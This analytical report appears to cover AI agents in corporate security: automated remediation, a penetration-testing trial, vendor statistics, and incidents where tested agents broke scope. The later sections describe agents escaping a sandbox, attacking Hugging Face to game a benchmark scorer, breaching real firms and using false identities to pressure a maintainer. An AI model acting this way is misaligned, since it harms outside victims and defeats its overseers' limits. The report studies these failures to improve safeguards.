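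In verified remediation, an agent starts with the assigned issue, the evidence and the team's instructions for working on its code. It drafts a fix and checks in a fresh copy of the system that the weakness is gone and the system still works normally. It can also look into whether the responsible team has started on the repair, and suggest wider protections. An engineer then reviews the fix, and an authorised person deploys it.

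At the retailer, the agent proposes removing all of the account's editing rights. In the copy, the weekly report still runs and the attempt to change an address now fails. But the finance reviewer knows that the same program also produces a quarterly report, which writes a date into each customer's record. The agent hadn't tested the quarterly report. It revises the fix so that the account can edit only the date, and the reviewer approves it.

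### How much the agents may do alone

OpenAI started with small batches that people reviewed, then removed manual steps as the results became more reliable. It decided separately how much work an agent could do and what changes it could make. An agent might investigate hundreds of findings overnight without permission to change live code. On Shahriar and colleagues' scale of autonomy, this is roughly level 2, at which agents work alone but need approval at critical points. According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, Cloudflare and the finance-software company Ramp also have agents draft patches for people to review.

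Daybreak Red Team divides the work among several agents. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) describes one agent that coordinates the assessment, others that read the code, look for attack routes and test whether a flaw is exploitable, and reviewers that check the results. A separate mechanism, Guardian, checks that the agents stay within scope. A second agent can catch a mistake that the first would repeat, though probably less often if both run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

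### Copies for a single use

OpenAI discards each copy after a single run so that changes made in one run can't affect the next. For example, an agent at the retailer might give the report account extra rights during an experiment and leave them in place. A second agent testing the patch in the same copy would then find that the account can still edit addresses, and might reject a good patch. A leftover restriction could make a useless patch appear to work. Testers restore cyber ranges between runs for the same reason.

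Working on an isolated copy of the system also lets an agent try things that could crash it or destroy data, but the copy has to be properly sealed off. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a later version of the company's description, describes copies that sit inside a private network. A central control system distributes the work, enforces policy and manages credentials through a proxy. The proxy can log in on an agent's behalf, so the agent doesn't need to hold the password. Separate software monitors the agents and the machines they run on.

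Building accurate copies of applications was hard because a modern application may depend on dozens of other services. If one is missing or has different settings, the copy behaves differently from the original. This delayed validation so much that OpenAI began with a few services it could run repeatedly.

Its engineers also had to check whether a test that failed to reproduce a weakness had run properly. If the retailer's customer database fails to start in the copy, the attempt to change an address fails too, and an agent that doesn't check why would report that the account is safe. The agent could guard against this by first trying to change an address from an account that should have permission, since a failure there would mean the copy is faulty.

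### A merged patch is not yet a deployed fix

After engineers merge a patch into the source code, someone still has to build the new version and install it on every machine. Many companies install updates gradually, so that a faulty one harms only a few users before anyone stops it. Some machines may miss the update.

Suppose 40 machines run a service and the patch has reached 36 of them. A retest on one randomly chosen machine has a 90% chance of passing. Even a retest on ten randomly chosen machines would miss all four unpatched ones about 30% of the time. To confirm that the patch has reached all 40, the company has to check every machine or have reliable records of which version each one runs.

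The retailer merges its fix on Tuesday, but the update doesn't reach its European system until Thursday. On Wednesday an agent retests the account there, using a dummy customer record that the company keeps for such tests. It can still change the address, so the issue stays open. On Friday the same attempt fails, both reports run normally, and the security team closes the issue.

When OpenAI found a similar gap in its own repairs, it ran a small trial of retests and then expanded them. Its system now posts a comment when it confirms a fix, but doesn't automatically reopen an issue when the fix fails a retest, because OpenAI was still working out how to allow for deployment delays. On that Wednesday, automatic reopening would have sent the retailer's finance team looking for a fault in a fix that hadn't been deployed yet.

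OpenAI proposes that other companies also retest deployed fixes, but they would have to build the retest themselves, presumably because each company deploys software in its own way. Daybreak Red Team can test whether a patch blocks an attack, but according to Pogorelec these tests run in isolated environments, so they don't show whether every machine has the patch. OpenAI gives a similar warning with a chart of its own urgent repairs: an issue marked as done may not have been independently checked after deployment.

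### Testing what the company believes to be true

The Defense Factory mostly searches for unknown weaknesses, but OpenAI also tests specific beliefs about its systems. Brockman calls these security invariants, "the security properties we believe to be true", and writes that the company tests them continuously across its products and infrastructure. An invariant might be that no machine in the test network can reach the payroll database. To test it, an agent inside that network tries to reach the database by any route within its scope. If it succeeds, the belief is false, even if no one has found a flaw in a particular program.

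A company can hold many such beliefs. With 50 separate networks, there are 2,450 possible one-way connections, and a change of settings in any network could open one. Conventional software can test each direct connection quickly, but indirect routes are harder to find. For example, the test network might reach a backup server that can reach payroll. Each connection may have a good reason to exist, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. An agent that follows each route onwards is more likely to notice the combination.

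A single successful connection disproves an invariant, but the agent may have missed a route even if all its attempts fail. Repeated tests are still useful after a repair. The retailer could adopt the invariant that its report account can edit only the date. If an engineer accidentally restores the old rights during a later upgrade, the next test will reveal it.

In the OpenAI playbook's one concrete example, AI models automate tests of isolation between networks and between workloads (the programs running on the company's machines). Neither Brockman nor the playbook lists the invariants or states how often the tests run, so it is hard to judge how much of the company they cover. OpenAI has good reason to test isolation, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own research models, which had escaped the controls around an evaluation.

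### Google's red-team agent

A company could repair every known flaw and still have security staff who take an hour to notice an intruder. Fabian proposes a red-team agent to test for such delays. He expects red teams to build it gradually, starting with an ordinary exercise run by people and automating one part of it, such as exploring the network or moving from one machine to another. Each exercise would add another part as a "subagent". Later, the team would connect the subagents through an orchestrator, a program that starts each one when it is needed and passes it the others' findings. Fabian thinks the system could carry out a whole simulated attack after a handful of exercises.

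An orchestrator can make an attack much shorter by removing the waiting between its parts. Suppose three subagents need five, five and ten minutes for their parts of an exercise, and a human tester spends half an hour reading results before starting each of the second and third subagents. The exercise takes 80 minutes. With an orchestrator and almost no waiting, the same work takes about 20 minutes. A security team that needs 50 minutes to stop an intruder would succeed only in the slower exercise.

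In the faster exercise, the agent might start at 10:00 from an employee's laptop and try to reach a harmless marker file on a protected server. An alarm goes off at 10:03, and the agent reaches the file at 10:20. An analyst opens the alert at 10:35 and disconnects the laptop at 10:50, half an hour too late. Faster detection would have changed little, because the alarm took only three minutes and the response took another 47. There may also be no flaw to patch.

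The company could instead let software disconnect a laptop as soon as this alarm goes off, which would have stopped the agent 17 minutes before it reached the file. But if the alarm goes off 20 times a day and 19 of those alarms are false, the software would also cut off 19 employees who had done nothing wrong. The company could limit the automatic response to machines that people can do without for a while, or block only the laptop's access to important servers. Brockman describes a compromise of this sort at OpenAI, which is connecting more alerts to limited automatic responses while people keep making the decisions with the greatest impact. AI sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them.

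The exercise is useful only if the agent behaves like a real attacker's agent. Fabian wants it to simulate the tools and techniques that attackers are developing, though he concedes that little is known about these. The company will overestimate its defences if the red team's agent is much easier to detect than a criminal's, and may spend money on automatic responses it doesn't need yet if the agent is much faster.

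*COHORT* (2026) criticises existing platforms that imitate attackers because they carry out attacks without proposing fixes or checking that the fixes work. Its own design replays attacks on an emulated network to strengthen that network. OpenAI is also bringing in people to challenge its defences. In early November it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its own staff, using OpenAI's models, in its next security drive.

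### A copy or the live network

Most of the Defense Factory's testing happens in copies, but a realistic test of detection needs the live network.

| Question | Isolated copy | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| Is a suspected flaw real? | Yes, if the copy matches the original | Yes, but proving it may do damage |
| Does a patch work without breaking anything? | Yes, for the functions tested | Only after customers depend on it |
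| Has every machine received the fix? | No | Yes, if the test covers every machine |
| Are there forgotten machines or settings? | Only if the copy includes them | Yes, if the agent can reach them |
| Will the security staff notice and react? | No | Yes, if they don't know about the test |

A company builds a copy of its systems from what it knows about them. If an administrator changed a setting by hand and never recorded it, the copy will probably have the official setting, and an agent will find nothing wrong. A server missing from the inventory will probably be missing from the copy too. Intruders hope to find unrecorded differences like these, so good results in a copy can give a company false confidence. A very complete copy may also contain real customer data and working passwords, which an intruder could steal as easily as from the original.

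Copies also vary in how closely they resemble a real network. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) discusses CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator whose model of a company network is too abstract to reproduce defenders' responses very faithfully. Another research system, CybORG, has a simplified simulation for fast training and a slower mode that uses virtual machines. An agent can practise a strategy thousands of times in the simulation, but can't use it to find out whether a particular patch works. Some companies build a more detailed working model of a real network, called a "digital twin". *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one from the security company Trend Micro in which attacking and defending agents improve by competing against each other, with less risk to real systems.

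On the live network, an agent may overload an old server, lock employees out of their accounts or change real data. It may also leave the network it has permission to test. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that a prototype from the security company Horizon3.ai did this in 2019, when it got past a badly configured firewall on a founder's home network and began scanning other systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model that the company trained specifically to stay within the scope researchers set.

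A company can reduce these risks by doing as little as possible on the live network. The retailer's agent first changed an address in a copy of the system, where a mistake would have done no harm. It then repeated only that action on the live system, using a dummy customer. It didn't need to explore the rest of the customer database, because by then it only had to check whether the fix had reached the live system.

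A test of detection is harder to limit in this way, because an agent that performs one harmless action may not set off the alarms that a real attack would. Security staff could instead practise against an agent in a copy of the network, which can be good training. But they would be expecting an attack, so the exercise wouldn't show how long they take to notice one during normal work.

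## What trials and deployments have found

The most direct comparison of attacking agents with people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). In this trial, ten security professionals and a range of AI agents attacked the computer science network of a large research university. The network has about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, and people were using it during the tests. The researchers work at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI.

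### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account on the network, and could work for up to ten hours within four days. The researchers also tested six existing agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which worked at once. A separate component checks that a finding is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

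The researchers scored each flaw by adding a severity weight, from 1 for purely informational findings to 8 for critical ones, to points for how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit. Testers who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got no exploitation points and lost a further fifth of those points' value. For example, a hypothetical high-severity flaw (5 points) rated 3 for detection and 4 for exploitation would earn 12 points if the tester exploited it and 7.2 if the tester only confirmed it.

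| Participant | Valid findings | Share of submissions valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
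| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone, and third on complexity and on the number of valid findings.

The existing agents did worse. Claude Code and one other agent refused the task, a third stalled while exploring the network, and Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in Codex, and none when run in another agent, CyAgent. On a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, though, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent (48.6% and 45.9%), so puzzle scores would not have predicted the gap on a real network.

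ARTEMIS submitted more false reports than the professionals did. In one case, it reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor configuration problems on the same page and moved on. But working from the command line also helped it. The professionals gave up on one old server because modern browsers would not load its web page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

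The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting it.

### The price of a finding

In their summary, Lin and colleagues say that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh of the 15 human and AI participants with any findings. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional.

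Cost per valid finding is a fairer measure. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, or about $87 per finding if each worked ten hours at $60 an hour. The better version of ARTEMIS cost about $66 per finding and the cheaper one about $30. The ARTEMIS figures leave out the cost of constant supervision. A researcher watched each agent and could stop it at any time, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Adding one supervisor at $20 an hour would raise the better version to $88 per finding, about the same as the professionals, and the cheaper version to $64.

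### How much ten people can show

The trial shows that in 2025 an AI agent could find serious weaknesses on a real network and outperform some working professionals. It is much weaker evidence that ARTEMIS is better than a typical professional. If both versions of ARTEMIS were only as good as a typical professional and chance decided the ranking, at least one of them would beat nine or more of the ten people about 32% of the time. The researchers say their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests.

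The trial's network consisted mainly of Unix-based systems, which suit an agent that works from the command line. The ranking might have been different at a company that runs everything through graphical Windows tools. Real penetration tests also usually last one or two weeks, which gives people time to follow up on what they find. The best professionals in the trial were already more likely than ARTEMIS to use one weakness to get further into the network.

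The trial can't show whether anyone would have caught the agents, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. No agent left its scope, but the agents were under constant supervision.

ARTEMIS also ran on models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since completed cyber ranges that their predecessors failed, so a 2026 model in the same software would probably find more vulnerabilities. It is harder to predict whether it would also submit fewer false reports.

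### Commercial agents

Codex and Claude Code are commercial products, but companies use them mainly for programming. The trial did not include XBOW, a closed commercial agent made for attacking systems. XBOW has a benchmark for attacks on web applications, but it is not independent evidence because it comes from the agent's seller.

Bug bounties offer a partial outside check, because the company that receives a report decides whether to pay for it. *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, mentions that AI has taken the top spot on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. That suggests outside companies found many of the AI's reports useful. But software that can examine hundreds of companies at once may reach the top through volume, so the ranking doesn't show how thoroughly it would test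 any one of them.

The newsletter also links to an account of a start-up's agent that broke into a running AI system at the consulting firm McKinsey. The attack took two hours and $20 in computing, and it exposed 46 million chat logs. The result is alarming, but a single success doesn't show how often the agent fails or whether a person would have found the same weakness just as quickly.

### OpenAI's figures

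In the largest deployments that companies have described, AI agents mostly search source code and test suspected flaws in isolated copies. OpenAI has published several figures from the emergency drive that grew into its Defense Factory.

On the first day of the drive, OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. It had mobilised more than 250 people, and teams began on urgent problems while others were still gathering existing findings into one list. OpenAI probably knew about some of the 53 already. It had also put most other work aside, so the number doesn't measure how much AI contributed.

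OpenAI identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and the agents reproduced 19.5% in a running system. If the 19.5% refers only to distinct findings rather than all of them, the agents reproduced about 12% of the total. The findings they didn't reproduce were not necessarily false, because at first the agents could run only selected services.

After this validation, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, compared with 18% and 45% for the two versions of ARTEMIS. OpenAI's agents had the advantage of source code and copies they could experiment on freely. A strict filter can also get a low rate by discarding real flaws that are hard to reproduce, and OpenAI doesn't report how many it missed.

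Agents wrote all of the fixes, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of them. This low rate is good evidence that the fixes rarely disrupted its services. It is weaker evidence that they removed the weaknesses, because an incomplete fix may cause no disruption and stay in place.

OpenAI gives no totals, but the percentages imply minimum numbers. A share that rounds to 0.53% requires at least 187 fixes, and one that rounds to 0.81% requires at least 123 findings. The true totals may be far higher. OpenAI also had no comparison group. It could have sent a random half of its findings through its old process and compared repair times. It had good reason not to in an emergency, but without such a comparison one can't separate the effect of the agents from that of 250 people working urgently.

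### Cloudflare, Ramp and Cursor

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the company, which runs a large internet network, had agents search 128 code repositories and test suspected flaws in a sandbox. The agents reported 20,799 possible flaws, and 12,057 remained after another agent tried to disprove them. Cloudflare then added 1,784 findings from another system and removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code. This left 7,245 for engineers to act on. Duplicates made up 39% of the combined pool, close to OpenAI's 37%.

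Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and a different one to judge them, and requires a working test for each confirmed flaw. It still does not claim to know how many flaws it misses, because nobody has a complete list to check against. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, writes in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that one of the hardest questions for a security engineer is how many flaws a body of code contains.

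Comparing repeated searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the code contains. Cloudflare found that a single run of its first, simpler tool caught only about half of the flaws that several runs did. Suppose two runs each find 50 flaws, and 25 of these are the same. If every flaw were equally easy to find and the runs were independent, the code would contain about 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 flaws. But the runs would give the same results if the code contained another 100 flaws too subtle for the model to find. Cloudflare's single runs favoured simpler flaws, so such an estimate is probably too low.

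Cloudflare also says its agents typically take about 14 hours to find some 80 distinct flaws in a repository of about 30,000 lines and draft fixes for them. Fixes for the ten or so most serious flaws reach live systems within five days, and the rest follow over 15 to 20 days, because people review the changes and the company introduces them gradually. Halving the agents' 14 hours would therefore hardly shorten the total. Cloudflare does not report how many of the 7,245 findings it has fixed, and it now sells a related service.

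Ramp's agents found and fixed about 100 security issues in six days. The company advertised this as taking "0 humans", but according to OpenAI's playbook, people review the fixes. Ramp struggled to reproduce complicated flaws in a running system, according to tl;dr sec, so an agent instead wrote a test in code that would pass only once the flaw was gone. Another agent, which challenged the findings, cut false positives by about 40% in a sample. That could leave reviewers with 6 false positives or 600, depending on whether there were 10 or 1,000 to begin with.

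The same newsletter says that Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, uses an agent to review new code before release. In two months, by Cursor's own count, the agent checked thousands of changes and stopped hundreds of security issues from reaching live systems, so their fixes didn't have to wait in a repair backlog.

| Account | What the agents worked on | Main result | Who judged the findings |
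|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Live university network | 9 valid findings in ten hours | The agent's developers, with IT staff |
| OpenAI | Its own code and isolated copies | 0.81% false positives after validation | OpenAI |
| Cloudflare | Its own code, with sandbox tests | 7,245 findings to act on | Cloudflare's agents |
| Ramp | Its own code | About 100 issues fixed in six days | Ramp's agents and reviewers |
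| Cursor | Its own new code | Hundreds of issues stopped | Cursor |

Only the top row is about an attack on a running network. The other rows are weak evidence of how well an agent would find stolen credentials, excessive permissions or a forgotten server, because a search of source code can miss these.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

The clearest public evidence on repair comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The company runs a dashboard and a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic (2026) reported 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

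VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review of the ledger, counts 217 flaws marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. On these numbers, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

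Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure of 12%, because it shows that maintainers have released patches for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 include patches from maintainers who never replied to the report, while VulnCheck used the ledger's narrower "fixed" status. The choice of count affects the trend even more. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so by its count maintainers patched 208 more in about eight weeks, rather than 15.

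Even so, reports arrive much faster than fixes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 1,596 reports and 97 fixes as of June. The share of reports with a fix has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one has tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the autumn rate of 26 patches a week, maintainers would need more than three years to clear that backlog, even if no new reports came in. They may speed up, since many of the reports are recent, and some will turn out to be false or not worth fixing.

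Confirmed flaws also wait in a queue before Anthropic reports them to maintainers. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. It says it lacks the capacity to report them all, and its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. During the delay, someone else may find the same flaw, which wastes work. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November.

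Anthropic has partly got around its bottleneck by sending 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at their request, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision. The 94.2% rate doesn't apply to such reports, because it covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed. It also counts candidates as valid even when they are duplicates or flaws that maintainers decide not to fix.

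Severity ratings add to maintainers' work. Garrity found that where both Claude and the maintainers had rated a flaw, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. If nearly every flaw is labeled urgent, the label no longer helps maintainers choose what to fix first. In late October, curl began accepting reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports.

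VulnCheck and Cornelißen both have a stake in this criticism. VulnCheck sells help with choosing what to patch, and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source projects. He reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, and he credits the checks on each finding before a maintainer sees it. A small project can choose easier cases, but the difference between 80% and 12% is large enough to take seriously.

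The ledger may be too pessimistic a guide to companies that attack their own systems, because a company can assign an engineer to fix a flaw, whereas Anthropic can't order a volunteer to do so. CyberScoop reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in Firefox 148. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed that many issues in its own systems, but doesn't say whether AI agents found them or how serious they were.

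When a software maker fixes flaws faster, its customers get more patches to install. Anthropic reports that a release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. This helps customers who install updates automatically, but those who already took weeks to patch may build up a longer backlog.

### Have there been fewer breaches?

OpenAI, Cloudflare and Anthropic count findings and fixes, not breaches. OpenAI's playbook recommends that companies measure coverage, the quality of findings, hand-offs, verified fixes, and effort and cost. A company could improve on all of these measures and still have as many breaches as before.

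The closest thing to a record of harm avoided is an anecdote from Anthropic, which reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This was a real benefit, but it came from detecting fraud, not from attacking the bank's network to test it.

As a rough guess, attackers would have exploited about three to nine of the 629 open-source flaws that maintainers have patched. The higher number is based on the share of flaws that attackers exploit in general, about 1.4%. The lower is based on the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, of which it found attacks on only two. Either number could matter a great deal, because a single flaw in widely used software can let attackers into thousands of organisations. But both are far smaller than the number of findings suggests,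 and organisations benefit only if they install the patches.

A single company can hardly prove that its agents prevent breaches. If it has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, it has a 59% chance of going five years without one even if the agents do nothing. To detect a fall from 10% to 5% in one year, a trial would need roughly 435 companies with agents and as many without. An insurer could perhaps run such a trial by offering agents to a random half of its customers. It would have to count breaches the same way in both groups, because companies with better detection will find intrusions that others miss and could appear less safe.

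## How attacking agents have failed and could fail

An attacking agent can also cause a breach. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents being tested on their hacking ability had attacked real organisations or people. The disclosures show in detail what an agent with a hacking task may do when it gets stuck, but they don't show how often a defensive agent goes wrong, because none of these agents was defending a network.

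### From a benchmark to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. It ran the agents in a closed environment with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages that could reach the internet.

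Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package store. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

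| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The store fails; staff find that agents have administrator access and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
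| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and spread |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents got into Hugging Face by combining login tokens that users had exposed online with flaws in the company's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They copied credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

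The Decoder reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. An article for the security training organisation SANS by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, gives about four days, perhaps counting from the agents' escape. The shorter estimate works out to about 290 actions an hour, well below the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike's Meyers attributed to AI agents. Most of the actions failed, and the attack succeeded more through persistence and shared discoveries than through speed.

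METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI (2026), said that they wanted the solutions. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden texts, but assumed that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. Hundreds of them therefore attacked another company to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

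### Detection and repairs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security signals with detecting the intrusion by connecting several of them. SANS adds that each of the agents' early probes had looked too minor to escalate. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. Four days later OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored on another service.

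Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The agents had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a person within minutes on any day. OpenAI restricted its research systems' internet access, moved risky work into better-isolated virtual machines, and stopped using the research model behind most of the attack. It also expanded automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

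OpenAI has some evidence that such safeguards help. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software from its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction, applied evenly, would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, which could be enough if one of them finds a way in and tells the others.

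### What the agents knew about their scope

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

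In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that everything was simulated.

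An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. That it stopped is encouraging, but one run isn't enough to show that newer models behave better. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

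AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people, because it had previously been unclear whether models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

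| Tester | What the agents were told | Internet access | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use only the specified flaw | Blocked, but agents got around the block | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | This is a simulation with no internet access | Open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs |
| AISI | No ban on targeting real people | Open on purpose | 10 of 122 runs |

The tasks and access differed between tests, so the last column isn't a ranking of the testers or their models. Even within AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

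Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a later assessment added a fourth incident. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

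Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the description becomes false but the instruction still applies. This improvement is easy to make, but OpenAI's agents had an instruction, and METR found that they knew they were violating it. The network and software that the agent can't change therefore also need to enforce the limits.

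### What carries over to defensive agents

A company that tests its own network is unlikely to recreate the conditions at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. The main model was a prototype trained to be highly persistent. No agent went outside its scope in the university trial, which was closely supervised.

The missing filters are a less reassuring difference, because defenders sometimes need models without them. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards, and at the end of August it was still developing safety practices for these partners.

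Impossible tasks may be even more common in defensive work. Suppose a company asks its agent to find a route from the office network to the payroll database, and there isn't one. The agent should report that it found nothing. The agents at OpenAI responded to impossible tasks by looking for other ways to get a passing score. Anthropic advises testers to confirm in advance that a challenge is solvable, but a company can't do that when it is testing to find out whether a route exists.

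The company can, however, accept "no route found" as a successful result and set a time limit. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned. But a patient criminal might find a route that the agent had no time to discover.

An agent on a live network can also do real harm in fewer steps. OpenAI's agents first had to escape from a test environment, but a company's agent may already be connected to a supplier's systems, which the company has no right to attack.

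### Outages and expensive clean-ups

OpenAI's package store failed on 4 July because the agents' activity overloaded it. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July. The delay was partly due to the investigation, since staff took the store offline after they discovered the compromise. The outage affected research, not customers, but a similar overload could stop an online shop or a hospital's booking system.

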